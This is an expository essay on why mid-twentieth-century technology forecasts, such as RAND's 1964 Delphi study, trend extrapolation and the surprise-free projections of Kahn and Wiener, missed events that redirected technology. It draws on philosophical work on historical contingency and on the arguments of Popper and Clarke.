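# Why technology forecasts miss the events that change technology's direction

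## Pace, nature and contingency: the distinctions needed

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict which technologies will exist, when they will arrive and what people will do with them. It became an organised business in the United States in the 1960s. One of its best-known early studies came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica that the US Air Force helped to fund. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) questioned 82 experts on six subjects, from automation to space travel, in four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart. Between rounds they showed the experts a summary of the group's answers, the core of the Delphi method.

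They drew a sketch of the world in 2000 from the answers. In it, people have landed on Mars, mining is under way on the Moon, and commercial rockets carry traffic around the Earth on ballistic paths. In the actual year 2000, nobody had set foot on the Moon since 1972, nobody had gone to Mars, and long-distance travellers still flew in jet airliners. Several hundred million people had access to the World Wide Web, many of them through computers they owned. RAND's experts had come close to predicting part of this, because they expected a central data store with wide access for information retrieval between 1975 and 1983. But none of their lists of expected developments includes a computer that a private person might own or a network on which anyone might publish.

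This contrast has two possible explanations. The experts may have misjudged the pace of progress, expecting rockets to advance faster than they did and computers more slowly, in which case better measurement would have helped. Or events after 1964 may have changed technology's direction, and no study of pace could have revealed them. The question is how often each explanation fits the record.

Forecasters in the 1960s did not always distinguish the pace of technological change from its nature. Pace is how soon or how quickly technologies arrive or improve. Nature is which technologies arrive, what people use them for and what they displace. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist Kay (1998) looked back at 1960s futurology and concluded that electronics, one extraordinary sector, had misled people into exaggerating how fast the world was changing. He measured change by productivity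 growth, which captures only pace, since cheaper computers and cheaper rockets could produce the same growth figure. In Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists*, the forecasters concede that neither the timing nor the nature of basic breakthroughs is predictable, with atomic fission as the example.

### Wrong dates, wrong technologies and omissions

A forecast can name the right technology and get the date wrong. Gordon and Helmer's science panel gave controlled fusion power an even chance of arriving by 1986, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1980 to 2000. No fusion plant was selling electricity by 2000. Fusion counts as a date error only provisionally, because nobody can yet tell whether it is late or will never arrive. Forecasts can also set dates too late. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own short retrospective, noted that the population panel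 had expected about 8 billion people by 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020.

The Delphi method suits this kind of error well because it produces a spread of dates as well as a central one. Gordon and Helmer found that when the median date for an event lay *x* years ahead, the middle half of the answers typically ran from about two-thirds of *x* to about five-thirds of *x*. An event that the panel expected in 2000, then 36 years off, would have a range from 1988 to 2024. This range expresses doubt about when the event will happen, and the charts also allow for "never", but they cannot show that something else might happen instead.

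A different failure occurs when a forecaster foresees a need or a capability but attaches the wrong technology or use to it. The automation panel listed newspapers and magazines that a facsimile machine would print in the home. News did later reach homes electronically, but people read it on screens. Some futurists were right about the technology for remote shopping but wrong about its use. Time reported that these sceptics thought it entirely feasible but were sure that it "will flop", because women liked to get out of the house and handle the merchandise.

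An omission is an important development that a forecast did not mention. The automation panel's final list has 25 items, including household robots, automated voting and centralised wire-tapping, but not privately owned computers. Marking each item on a list right or wrong, as later researchers did with the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967, does not reveal what the list left out.

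None of these errors is by itself evidence that history took an unforeseeable turn. The sceptics about remote shopping were wrong because they misjudged shoppers, not because some event intervened. A forecaster can also omit something that was bound to happen. To blame a miss on contingency, one has to show both that the forecast was wrong and that events could have gone differently.

### What it is for an event to be contingent

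The most careful work on contingency comes from the philosophy of biology. In his book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether evolution would produce the same animals if it ran again from an earlier point, and he thought it would not. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty (2006) showed that Gould had used the word "contingency" for two separate claims.

In one sense of contingency, which Beatty calls the unpredictability version, identical ancestors in identical environments may still evolve differently. Gould's example was the mass extinction that followed the burst of new animal forms in the early Cambrian, some 570 million years ago on the dating he used. If chance decided which of the equally well-adapted forms survived, a replay of evolution might leave descendants of *Opabinia*, an extinct creature of the period, and no vertebrates.

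The other claim is that later outcomes depend on earlier states. This is not true of every process. A marble at rest in the bottom of a bowl could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so its position does not show where it started. Gould held that in evolution the starting point does affect the outcome. Whales and fish both lack legs, but whales still have the rudiments of a pelvis because they descend from four-legged animals.

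*Historicity and Explanation* (2019) distinguishes an event that is contingent *per se* from later events that are contingent *upon* it. Beatty also combined the two senses in one definition, in which the earlier states of a historically contingent sequence are necessary, or nearly so, for the outcome but not sufficient for it. In technology, a contingent event is one that could easily have gone otherwise and on which later outcomes depend. Dropping the marble meets only the first condition, because it could have been dropped elsewhere but would still have come to rest in the same place.

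*Historical Contingency* (Ben-Menahem, 1997) treats contingency as a matter of degree. An outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to its initial conditions, and outcomes with little sensitivity are close to necessary. The test is to imagine small changes in the circumstances and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred. Contingency in this sense differs from chance, because an event can have causes at every step and still be highly contingent if slightly different causes would have led to a very different outcome.

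Academic usage often blurs the distinction between contingency and chance. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* collects some definitions that equate contingency with chance or unpredictability, and others that tie it to free choice. Bouterse (2016), in *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, asks a better question: whether all or most of the paths that were open would have converged on where we are now. This question is about how causes work, and it applies even to a world without randomness. A historian of technology can therefore show contingency without finding a chance event, by showing that a modest change in circumstances would have put technology on a different course and that it would not have drifted back.

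### Redirecting events and their lookalikes

A redirecting event is a contingent event that changes the nature of later technology, not only its pace. Had it gone the other way, people would have built different things or used the same things for different purposes. It is radically contingent when no measured trend contained it. Trend extrapolation extends a measured past curve into the future, so it works only for quantities that people already measure, such as the speed of aircraft or the output of power stations. If an event creates a new quantity worth measuring, that quantity has no past data, so a forecaster could extend every available curve correctly and still miss the event.

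Gordon and Helmer acknowledged this limit. They wrote that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected" and had to concentrate on narrowing down the dates of things one could extrapolate from the present. As a partial remedy, they reasoned that need leads to invention and asked the science panel to name breakthroughs that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years. This can turn up answers to needs that people already feel, but it is little help with an invention whose main use people discover only after they have it.

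Unpredictability alone is one of several other things that can be mistaken for radical contingency. In December 1903 Wilbur and Orville Wright tossed a coin to decide who would fly first. Wilbur won but stalled and damaged the machine, and Orville made the first successful flight three days later. Nobody could have predicted the result of the toss, but it is hard to find anything in the later history of aircraft that depended on it.

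A sudden jump along an expected path, however dramatic, is not a change of direction either. Gordon and Helmer asked their weapons panel to date each system twice, once under existing policy and once under a crash programme. For more than half of the systems, the experts thought a crash programme would cut the remaining wait by at least half. A government's decision to launch such a programme may depend on one meeting or one scare, so it can be thoroughly contingent, but the resulting weapon is still one that was already on the list. The experts could even allow for this uncertainty in their forecasts. When they had to give a single date that took account of both possibilities, their precision fell by only about 30 percent in the median case.

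A rare but foreseeable disaster is a less clear case. The RAND panel on war put the chance of another major war at 10 percent within ten years, and at 20 or 25 percent within twenty-five (Gordon and Helmer print both figures). It thought a war would most probably begin when a political crisis or a smaller war escalated, and its members proposed 42 measures to make one less likely. The population figure for 1984 came with the explicit proviso that no third world war had taken place, which makes it a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated assumption does. The experts could do all this because they could name the event in advance. A war might also redirect technology, but a probability of war does not forecast what the war would lead people to build.

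### A hard case: the World Wide Web

Tim Berners-Lee, an English computer scientist, proposed the Web in March 1989 while working at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The timing depended a good deal on one person at one institution having an idea for linking its information together, but something like the Web would probably have arrived anyway. Hypertext, which is text with links that a reader can follow, and the internet both already had long histories. In 1991, a team at the University of Minnesota released Gopher, a rival system for finding documents over the internet. Futurists had also predicted this kind of service. Time magazine reported in 1966 that people would obtain the contents of libraries at home by dialling a code.

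Ben-Menahem's test is whether an outcome would survive a change in the events before it. If Berners-Lee had taken a different job, a public system of linked documents would probably still have appeared, some years earlier or later. His 1989 proposal could have gone otherwise, but it mostly affected timing, so by the definition above it changed the pace of technology, not its direction. The Web's absence from the 1964 RAND lists is still an omission, but it is a poor example of radical contingency, because a more imaginative panel might have put together the pieces that its contemporaries were already describing.

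This verdict depends on how specifically one describes the outcome. Beatty discusses a natural experiment in which the biologist Jonathan Losos and his colleagues compared *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of the islands, yet each island has a short-legged lizard that lives on twigs and a longer-legged one that lives on tree trunks and the ground. It seems that evolution would again produce a lizard fit for twigs, but not the same species.

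The Web can be treated the same way. "Documents that people can reach over a network" was probably coming. A single system that anyone could use and build on without paying for a licence is a narrower description, and it may have depended on CERN's decision in April 1993 to put the Web's software into the public domain. If CERN had charged for the software, the public might have ended up with several closed services. If so, the terms of release are a better candidate for a redirecting event than the invention was. This is conjecture, and with only one Web to study, the evidence is weaker than it was for the lizards, which biologists could compare across four islands.

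An accident of timing can also affect what happens later. If a five-year delay had allowed a commercial network to sign up most households first, the order of arrival would have shaped what followed. Economists call this path dependence. How long a delay is plausible depends on how many other people were close to the same idea, and historians have found many cases of such multiple discovery.

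## 1945 to 1970: how forecasters came to ask how fast

The forecasters of the 1960s worked hardest on timing, but General Henry Arnold did not ask for dates when he commissioned the first big study of this kind. In September 1944 Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, met the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán at La Guardia Field in New York and asked him for a report on the future of air power. As Gorn recounts in *Prophecy Fulfilled* (1994), Arnold had seen aggressors in both world wars try to keep the United States neutral, then seen American power turn decisively against them. He concluded that the next aggressor would attack the United States first. The country would have no time to mobilise, so it would need better weapons than its enemy from the first day.

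Arnold told the scientists to think twenty years ahead. His memoirs, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward New Horizons*, list supersonic aircraft, aircraft without crews, better bombs, television, weather and atomic energy among the subjects he wanted them to consider. He set no deadline. Von Kármán recruited 33 colleagues, mostly from Caltech and MIT, and their report, *Toward New Horizons* (1945), ran to fourteen volumes with titles such as "High Speed Aerodynamics" and "High Temperature Materials". They mainly asked what physics would allow. *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn, 1988) describes how they started from advanced theory and related it to military aims.

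The Air Force repeated the exercise about once a decade, at Woods Hole in Massachusetts in 1957 and 1958 and again in Project Forecast in 1964. Gorn found that independent scientists steadily lost influence to military engineers. The studies all tried to predict scientific trends ten to thirty years ahead and match them with weapon requirements, the foreign threat, cost and ease of manufacture. Officers ordering a weapon need to know when it will be ready, so dates probably mattered more to them than to von Kármán's professors.

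Arnold also helped set up Project RAND in 1946, with Edward Bowles of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several Douglas Aircraft Company executives. According to RAND, the founders wanted the Air Force to keep benefiting from civilian scientific thinking after the war, and they gave the project a broad mandate with special emphasis on long-term issues. By 1966 the Air Force was paying RAND $15 million a year, Time reported. General Electric spent more than $7 million a year on TEMPO, a group of 200 scientists, economists and engineers in Santa Barbara who studied the future. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* credits RAND and the aerospace company TRW with much of the field's early impetus.

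RAND researchers then took this work to new institutions. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist known for his writing on nuclear war, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. It advised the government on military and foreign policy, and Kahn and Anthony Wiener developed their surprise-free projections there. Olaf Helmer, co-author of the 1964 Delphi study, left RAND to help found the Institute for the Future in Middletown, Connecticut, in 1968. According to *Futurism* (Oxenfeldt, 1973), a US Navy-funded survey of the field, the institute's prospectus projected a budget of a million dollars in the first year and a professional staff of several hundred within a few years.

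These patrons wanted different things from a forecast. Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, writes that military forecasters wanted to anticipate Soviet nuclear strategy, while civilian officials hoped to see further ahead in economic and social policy. Private foundations had their own purposes. The Ford Foundation, for example, supported a Paris group led by the French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel, who was more interested in choosing between possible futures. But Oxenfeldt concluded that the field began and grew quickly because of government money, and he thought this might explain its heavy emphasis on weapons and international relations. That is a reasonable explanation of the field's subjects, but it does not explain why forecasters asked for dates when they turned to medicine or teaching.

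### The Delphi method, round by round

RAND first used Delphi to estimate a number. In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts to take the position of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. They questioned the experts separately because people in a meeting may give way to a persuasive speaker or the majority, and are reluctant to abandon an opinion they have stated in public.

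Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people for the 1964 study, and 82 took part. Thirty-five worked at RAND, seven were its consultants and 40 had no connection with it. The largest groups were engineers (20) and physical scientists (17). There were also five writers, and the participants included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Each subject had its own panel, which returned an average of 14 or 15 questionnaires per round. The forecast of a permanent lunar base long before 2000 came from the space panel alone. Time later reported that 82 scientists had agreed on it, although many of the 82 were not scientists.

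The science panel, for example, worked in four rounds. In the first, the experts named breakthroughs, from which the researchers compiled a list of 49 items.

In the second round, each expert divided 100 percentage points of probability for each item among a series of periods, the last beginning after 2013. The researchers used these figures to work out the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance of happening. An expert who put 20 percent on the first period and 30 percent on the second, for instance, would reach 50 percent at the end of the second. For reliable weather forecasts, the median (the middle year when all the experts' years are put in order) was 1975. A quarter of the answers fell before the lower quartile, 1972, and a quarter after the upper quartile, 1988.

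For the third round, Gordon and Helmer judged that the panel had reached a reasonable consensus on ten of the items. They told the panel what the consensus was on each and invited objections. They chose 17 of the other 39 to pursue and asked any expert whose date fell outside a stated range to give a brief reason. In the fourth round they sent out the majority's view with the minority's reasons and asked for dates again. One item was the chemical correction of hereditary defects. The majority expected this by 2000, but a minority thought it would come later or never, because doctors would have to intervene in the embryo and could not reach the embryo to do so. The median stayed at 2000, and the quartiles moved from 1989 and 2015 to 1990 and 2010.

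The dates for drugs that control personality were far less stable. The median was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth, even though the panel had by then read a minority's argument that research had barely begun and that public hostility would delay it. News from laboratories can hardly explain a shift of 67 years within months. The researchers had changed the wording from "popular use" of such drugs to socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, and in the last round they excluded alcohol. They suspected that the clearer wording had helped narrow the range but were less sure why the median had moved. It probably moved in part because the experts were settling which technology the item described, but the study recorded the change as a new date.

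The final results look like this selection from Gordon and Helmer:

| Item | Median date | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks every aircraft | 1974 | 1970 to 1977 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and planning | 1979 | 1977 to 1997 |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987 to 2000 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983 to 2000 |
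| Commercial transport by ballistic rocket | 2000 | 1985 to never |
| Direct link between a brain and a computer (science panel) | 2020 | 1990 to never |
| Education by recording information directly on the brain | 2600 | 1997 to never |
| Military force on the Moon | never | 1999 to never |

Once weather control was on the list in these words, the panel had little left to estimate except the year. The researchers invited additions in the second questionnaire and included several new items in the third. They also dropped 26 of the 58 systems the weapons panel proposed, after a majority judged them infeasible or ineffective. One objection to the method was that it disadvantaged a lone far-sighted expert. Gordon and Helmer partly agreed, and admitted they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and explored some of the items rejected early.

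Three panels of experts also gave the year by which they felt 90 percent confident that an event would happen. This was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for an even chance, so an event with an even chance of arriving within 20 years would be 90 percent likely within 36.

When the researchers repeated a question, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its earlier width. Andersson observes that users of Delphi treated this convergence as accuracy. But experts may converge because they have learned something, or only because they have seen the middle of the group's answers. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their feedback put mild, anonymous social pressure on the panel. They also left open whether Delphi produced a better consensus than a round-table discussion would.

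### How forecasters extended a curve

Trend extrapolation starts from measurements rather than the judgements that Delphi collects. In the simplest version, the forecaster assumes that a quantity doubles in a fixed time *D*, so after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*). Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, made the best-known case for such growth in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He counted journals, papers and scientists and found that their numbers had doubled every 10 to 15 years for about three centuries. At 15 years per doubling, 300 years contain 20 doublings, which multiply the starting figure by about a million.

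Price did not think this growth could last. He joked that another century of it would give the world two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He expected the curve to bend into an S. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic, *x*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed and *t*₀ is the date when the quantity reaches half the ceiling. Long before *t*₀, the curve is almost indistinguishable from steady doubling. This makes it hard to use, because the forecast depends on the ceiling, and early data may fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well.

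Robert Ayres, a physicist who had worked at the Hudson Institute, promoted a way round this problem in *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969). When one device reaches its limits, another often takes over, but engineers who know the first device well can see those limits and tend to forecast that progress will slow. Ayres therefore recommended plotting the S-curves of successive technologies on one chart and drawing an envelope curve that touches their upper edges. The forecaster can then extend the envelope without knowing which device will come next.

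Particle accelerators, whose energies the physicist M. Stanley Livingston charted in the 1950s, were a favourite example. In 1932 the best machines gave protons an energy of about 1 million electronvolts. In 1960 a new machine at Brookhaven, New York, reached 33 billion, a 33,000-fold increase in 28 years, or tenfold about every 6.2 years. This growth took a succession of designs. The ordinary cyclotron reached its practical limit at a few tens of millions of electronvolts, a modified version reached several hundred million, and ring-shaped synchrotrons reached the billions.

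If the line continued, the energy would reach about 2,000 billion electronvolts in 1971 and 2,800 billion in 1972. The next large American accelerator, near Chicago, started up in 1972 at only 200 billion, one-fourteenth of the forecast. But a collider that opened at CERN in 1971 fired two beams at each other instead of one beam at a fixed target, and it could produce collisions equivalent to those of a single beam of 1,500 to 2,000 billion electronvolts. Measured this way, progress had stayed close to the line. An envelope curve can thus predict performance correctly without showing what kind of machine will deliver it, and the forecaster may not know in advance which measure of performance will still make sense.

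Experts did not always follow the curves. Gordon and Helmer's population panel forecast 5.1 billion people for 2000, far fewer than extending past growth implied, because its members expected people to adopt birth control. Forecasters often had no such specific reason to expect a trend to change for a new machine or medicine, and the curve was the best available guide.

### Toffler on the rate and direction of change

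The American journalist Alvin Toffler made the most famous statement about pace from these years in *Future Shock* (1970). He argued that the rate of change has its own consequences, which are sometimes more important than those of its direction. On its own, this claim sounds like a defence of forecasters who only estimated dates.

Toffler was writing about how people adapt. By "future shock" he meant the stress and disorientation people suffer when they experience too much change in too short a time. He compared it with the culture shock of travellers, who, unlike people with future shock, can go home. Part of his evidence came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who gave points to life events and found that people with high recent totals were more likely to fall ill. The points reflect how much adjustment an event demands, whether or not it is welcome, so marriage counts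 for 50 and dismissal from a job for 47.

If this is right, a society could suffer from rapid change even if every change were an improvement. Forecasters still need to consider direction, because somebody deciding whether to build airports or rocket ports needs to know which vehicles people will use, however stressful the transition. Toffler himself wrote at length about what would change, including disposable goods, temporary organisations and new kinds of family. In a later book he denied that futurists were trying to predict the future. Andersson calls this not entirely truthful, given RAND's long record of trying to do so.

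### Why forecasters emphasised pace

Military lead times are the most obvious explanation, but they account better for the Air Force's spending on forecasts than for civilians' interest in dates. An air force that fears a surprise attack must order weapons years before it needs them. The dates in the 1964 study are consistent with this. Half of the weapons panel's median dates lay within about 10 years, compared with 20 years for automation and space and 25 for science. But the science panel answered the same sort of question about synthetic protein and artificial organs, which the military was not waiting to order. And *Toward New Horizons* put physics before dates, even though scientists wrote it during and just after a war.

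There is more direct evidence about the form of the questions. Researchers can take the median of fifteen dates, but not of fifteen different inventions. Asking for dates let Gordon and Helmer combine opinions, measure disagreement and show that it was shrinking. But Delphi did not require dates. In the same study, they asked the war panel to rate measures for preventing war by desirability, effectiveness and the chance that governments would adopt them, and the automation panel rated ten remedies for unemployment in the same way. They could also have asked experts to rate several possible uses of a computer, or several rivals to the jet airliner, but they chose to ask for dates, which the method made easy to process.

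The available data also encouraged forecasters to ask how fast technology would advance. Price could count scientific papers back to the seventeenth century, but nobody had comparable data on how people would use a machine that did not yet exist. The availability of data explains the curves well but Delphi less well, since RAND developed Delphi for questions that existing data and theory could not answer.

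The experience of the previous half-century must also have mattered. Less than 44 years separated the Wright brothers' first flight from Chuck Yeager's flight faster than sound in October 1947, and the first satellite followed ten years later. The mistakes that futurists remembered were mostly predictions that had been too cautious. Time gave two examples: leading American scientists had derided the idea of an accurate intercontinental missile soon after the Second World War, and Britain's Astronomer Royal had called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Both mistakes were about whether something could be done soon, so a forecaster who learned from them would be readier to believe in the next large rocket, but would not learn to ask whether anyone would want to travel in it.

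Some critics add that forecasters believed technology developed under its own momentum, so that people could only learn its timetable and prepare. The envelope curve does assume this momentum, because it treats invention as a steady supply. Andersson also connects American forecasting with modernisation theory, which social scientists developed as an alternative to Marxism. The theory described societies as passing through stages, and if the stages are known, the main uncertainty is when each will arrive. But the forecasters often said that people could change the future. Gordon and Helmer believed that suitable policies could raise the chance of avoiding a world war by 1984 from at least 80 percent to 95 percent. Helmer saw forecasting as a way of choosing the best possible future, and the physicist Dennis Gabor, who took part in the 1964 study, held that people could invent futures even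 though they could not predict them.

There is also strong evidence that forecasters considered what kinds of change might come. The four panels that dated technologies produced 136 entries, with a few duplicates, and Kahn and Wiener added their list of 100 innovations three years later. Some entries surprised Gordon and Helmer, including the suggestions that nations might claim parts of the sea floor and that computers might become "colleagues" instead of servants. These surprises came from the stage in which experts could write what they liked. The science panel spent one round mainly on that task and the next three mainly on dates and disagreements about them. The forecasters tested their ideas about what would come much less thoroughly than they tested the timing.

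### An old claim about acceleration

Forecasters usually justified their interest in pace by asserting that change was accelerating. In their first questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer told the science panel it was "easy to observe" that innovation was becoming steadily faster and that the delay between an invention and its use was shrinking. The experts read this before they answered any questions. *Time* went further, stating as fact that technology had advanced more in the past 50 years than in the previous 5,000.

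The American historian Henry Adams had made much the same claim two generations earlier. In a 1904 essay he proposed a "law of acceleration" and supported it by observing that the world's coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He too feared that the human mind might not keep up.

When a quantity grows exponentially at a steady rate, most of the total is always recent. If it doubles every 15 years, about 90 percent of the total dates from the last 50 years, whether one looks back from 1966 or from 1866. Price made this point about the popular remark that most of the scientists who have ever lived are alive today. With the same doubling time and working lives of 45 years, the proportion is seven-eighths, as it would have been in the eighteenth century. The remark is accurate, but it does not show that the growth rate has risen or that the present is unusual.

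One of Gordon and Helmer's panellists rejected the premise, writing that technological change was "no more rapid now than it has been over the past 100 years". The researchers printed the comment in an appendix, but it could not affect the results because the questionnaire had no item on whether change was accelerating.

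## 1957 to 1973: what forecasters said about turning points

While RAND and its imitators refined their methods for estimating dates, several well-known writers, some of them forecasters themselves, argued that nobody could forecast the most important changes. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science at the London School of Economics, made the most sweeping argument. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked "historicism", his name for theories that claim to predict human development from laws or rhythms in history. Marxism was his main example. As naimisha_forest recounts in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had developed most of the book by 1935, but he thought it showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface he claimed to have refuted historicism.

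McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, examines the refutation in its five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
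5. Therefore historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

### Popper's premises

It is hard to deny that knowledge influences history, and McDonough gives antibiotics as an example. In a passage quoted by the blogger ayjay, Popper thought even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept this. But the influence varies in degree, and Popper claimed to rule out predicting developments only to the extent that new knowledge affects them.

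Popper's argument applies well to technology, because a new machine often depends on something its makers have recently learned. But people can also redirect technology without learning anything new. CERN's decision to give away the Web's software, for example, concerned a system that already existed. Popper's argument gives no reason to think such choices are unpredictable, so it covers only some of the events that might change technology's direction.

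Popper's argument depends mainly on his claim that future knowledge is unpredictable. He found this convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, spokes and hub, and in doing so invents it himself. The University of Turku's *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science* quotes MacIntyre and notes that he limited the claim to radically new concepts.

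Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. He developed one separately and published it in *The Open Universe* (1982). It is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, the predictor would have to finish the work to know the result, and by then it would be too late to predict it. Popper applied the same reasoning to a whole society of predictors.

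Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people do not know yet, then nobody knows it now. Similarly, students cannot answer the questions they cannot answer, but this does not show that an exam contains any such questions. Popper would need evidence that future discoveries will surprise people, and the article accepts that past discoveries have done so and that future ones probably will. This makes his premise a well-supported generalisation, which is weaker than he wanted but still a problem for forecasters.

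Another reply is that people can foresee a result without foreseeing its details. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke came closer to the details with communications satellites. In American Heritage, he traced the idea of relaying radio and television by satellite to a paper he had published in 1945. In December 1958, an orbiting missile broadcast President Eisenhower's Christmas message. The Turku essay adds that people can also judge research without knowing its outcome. For example, they can expect a well-designed experiment to help settle whether fusion power will be profitable without knowing the answer themselves.

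This reply holds when people can already describe what the invention will do. Clarke knew about rockets and radio, and RAND's experts could ask for general immunisation against viruses because they knew what immunity was. The reply fails when people lack the concept behind the invention. A physician in 1890 might have wanted a better way to find a bullet in a patient's body, but could hardly have forecast X-rays.

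Even if both premises are true, they show only that nobody can predict the whole course of history. Parts of it may still be predictable. Popper himself exempted forecasts of what will happen under certain conditions, such as an economist's estimate of what a tax cut will do. RAND's population forecast for 1984 was also conditional, since it assumed there would be no third world war.

However, the exemption can make a forecast less useful. The English economist Thomas Malthus expected population to outgrow the food supply, and McDonough attributes his failure to later advances in farming that Malthus could not have known about. Malthus could have protected himself by adding "unless farming improves", but his readers would still have wanted to know whether farming would improve.

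### Clarke on nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke sorted failed predictions into two kinds. One, a failure of nerve, occurs when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. One of his examples was A. W. Bickerton, a professor who argued in 1926 that a rocket could never reach the Moon. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine yields less than 1,500 (quoted in Arsov, 2025, *Quotes*).

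Clarke replied that only the payload has to escape Earth's gravity, since a rocket burns most of its fuel close to the Earth. If an explosive has a tenth of the necessary energy per gram, the rocket has to burn at least ten grams of it for each gram of payload. Kerosene and liquid oxygen also contain more energy by weight than nitroglycerine, as rocket pioneers had already pointed out.

A failure of imagination occurs when the vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not allow that they might exist. Clarke considered this less blameworthy. The French philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope, which identifies elements from the light they emit or absorb, proved him wrong within decades. The physicist Ernest Rutherford mocked the idea of harnessing the energy in atoms and died in 1937, two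 years before scientists announced the fission of uranium. Clarke thought that this discovery made atomic energy inevitable and that the war only sped up its development, which might otherwise have taken most of a century.

Clarke concluded that breakthroughs of this kind "can never be anticipated", and that no picture of the future could be valid if it ignored them. He asked would-be prophets to imagine themselves in 1900 and consider how much of the technology of his own day the best scientists would have found incomprehensible. He thought Galileo or Archimedes would soon understand a diesel engine or a helicopter, but would be baffled by a television set or a nuclear reactor.

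Clarke also made a table of expected and unexpected inventions. The expected column contains automobiles, flying machines, submarines and robots, along with things nobody has built, such as teleportation. The unexpected column includes X-rays, nuclear energy, transistors, photography and sound recording. In The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly suggests that Clarke compiled the table by asking whether each invention would perplex a brilliant person from the past, not by searching the literature for early mentions. This does not quite fit every entry, because Leonardo da Vinci could probably have understood a needle following a groove, yet sound recording is listed as unexpected.

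Kelly thinks people expect an invention when they can picture it by analogy with something familiar. He counts the Web as expected, because people had long wanted a universal library. If he is right, surprises will tend to come from invisible forces, such as the radiation Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895.

However, an unexpected invention is not necessarily contingent. Many physicists in 1895 owned the kind of tube Röntgen used, so someone else would probably have found X-rays fairly soon. Clarke's table records what earlier thinkers could not have imagined, but it does not identify the inventions that might never have been made.

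Unlike other forecasters of the era, who were preoccupied with dates, Clarke insisted that his only concern was "with what, not with when", but his book ends with a dated chart. It puts fusion power in 1990 and climate control in 2070, according to tinerj, a contributor to a pilots' forum who copied out some of the entries.

Clarke was no more consistent about surprises. In a talk that the California Institute of Technology printed in about 1970, he named two developments that would make any discussion of the future meaningless, contact with intelligent extraterrestrials and ultra-intelligent machines. He expected the machines "probably by the year 2001". He then described life in 2001 at length, though the description made sense only if the machines had not arrived. It included dehydrated meals that a kitchen machine would reconstitute and household servants that people might breed from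 chimpanzees.

### The surprise-free projection

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener handled the problem more systematically in *The Year 2000* (1967). The book grew out of a commission that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences created in October 1965, chaired by the sociologist Daniel Bell. The commission asked Kahn for a baseline of likely developments. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) collects what Kahn and Wiener wrote about how far readers should trust the result.

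Their baseline was the surprise-free projection, which extends current trends with as much sophistication as current knowledge allows. They grouped these trends under thirteen headings and expected them to continue for at least 33 years, although some might level off. They used the projection to build a "Standard World" and "canonical variations" that departed from it in limited ways.

They did not claim that the standard version was likely. They wrote that the most surprising thing that could happen over twenty or thirty years might be "an absence of surprises". If readers imagined a thousand possible futures, the surprise-free one might have a probability well below one in a hundred and still be more probable than any other.

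Suppose the surprise-free future is one of 1,000 possible futures and has a probability of 0.9 percent. The other 999 share the remaining 99.1 percent, or about 0.1 percent each on average. The surprise-free future is then about nine times as likely as the average alternative, but it will still almost certainly not happen. The same applies to the thirteen trends. If each had a 90 percent chance of continuing, independently of the rest, the chance of all thirteen continuing would be 0.9^13, or about 25 percent. Kahn and Wiener thought the trends reinforced one another, which would raise this figure, but a projection that needs all of them is still less certain than any one of them.

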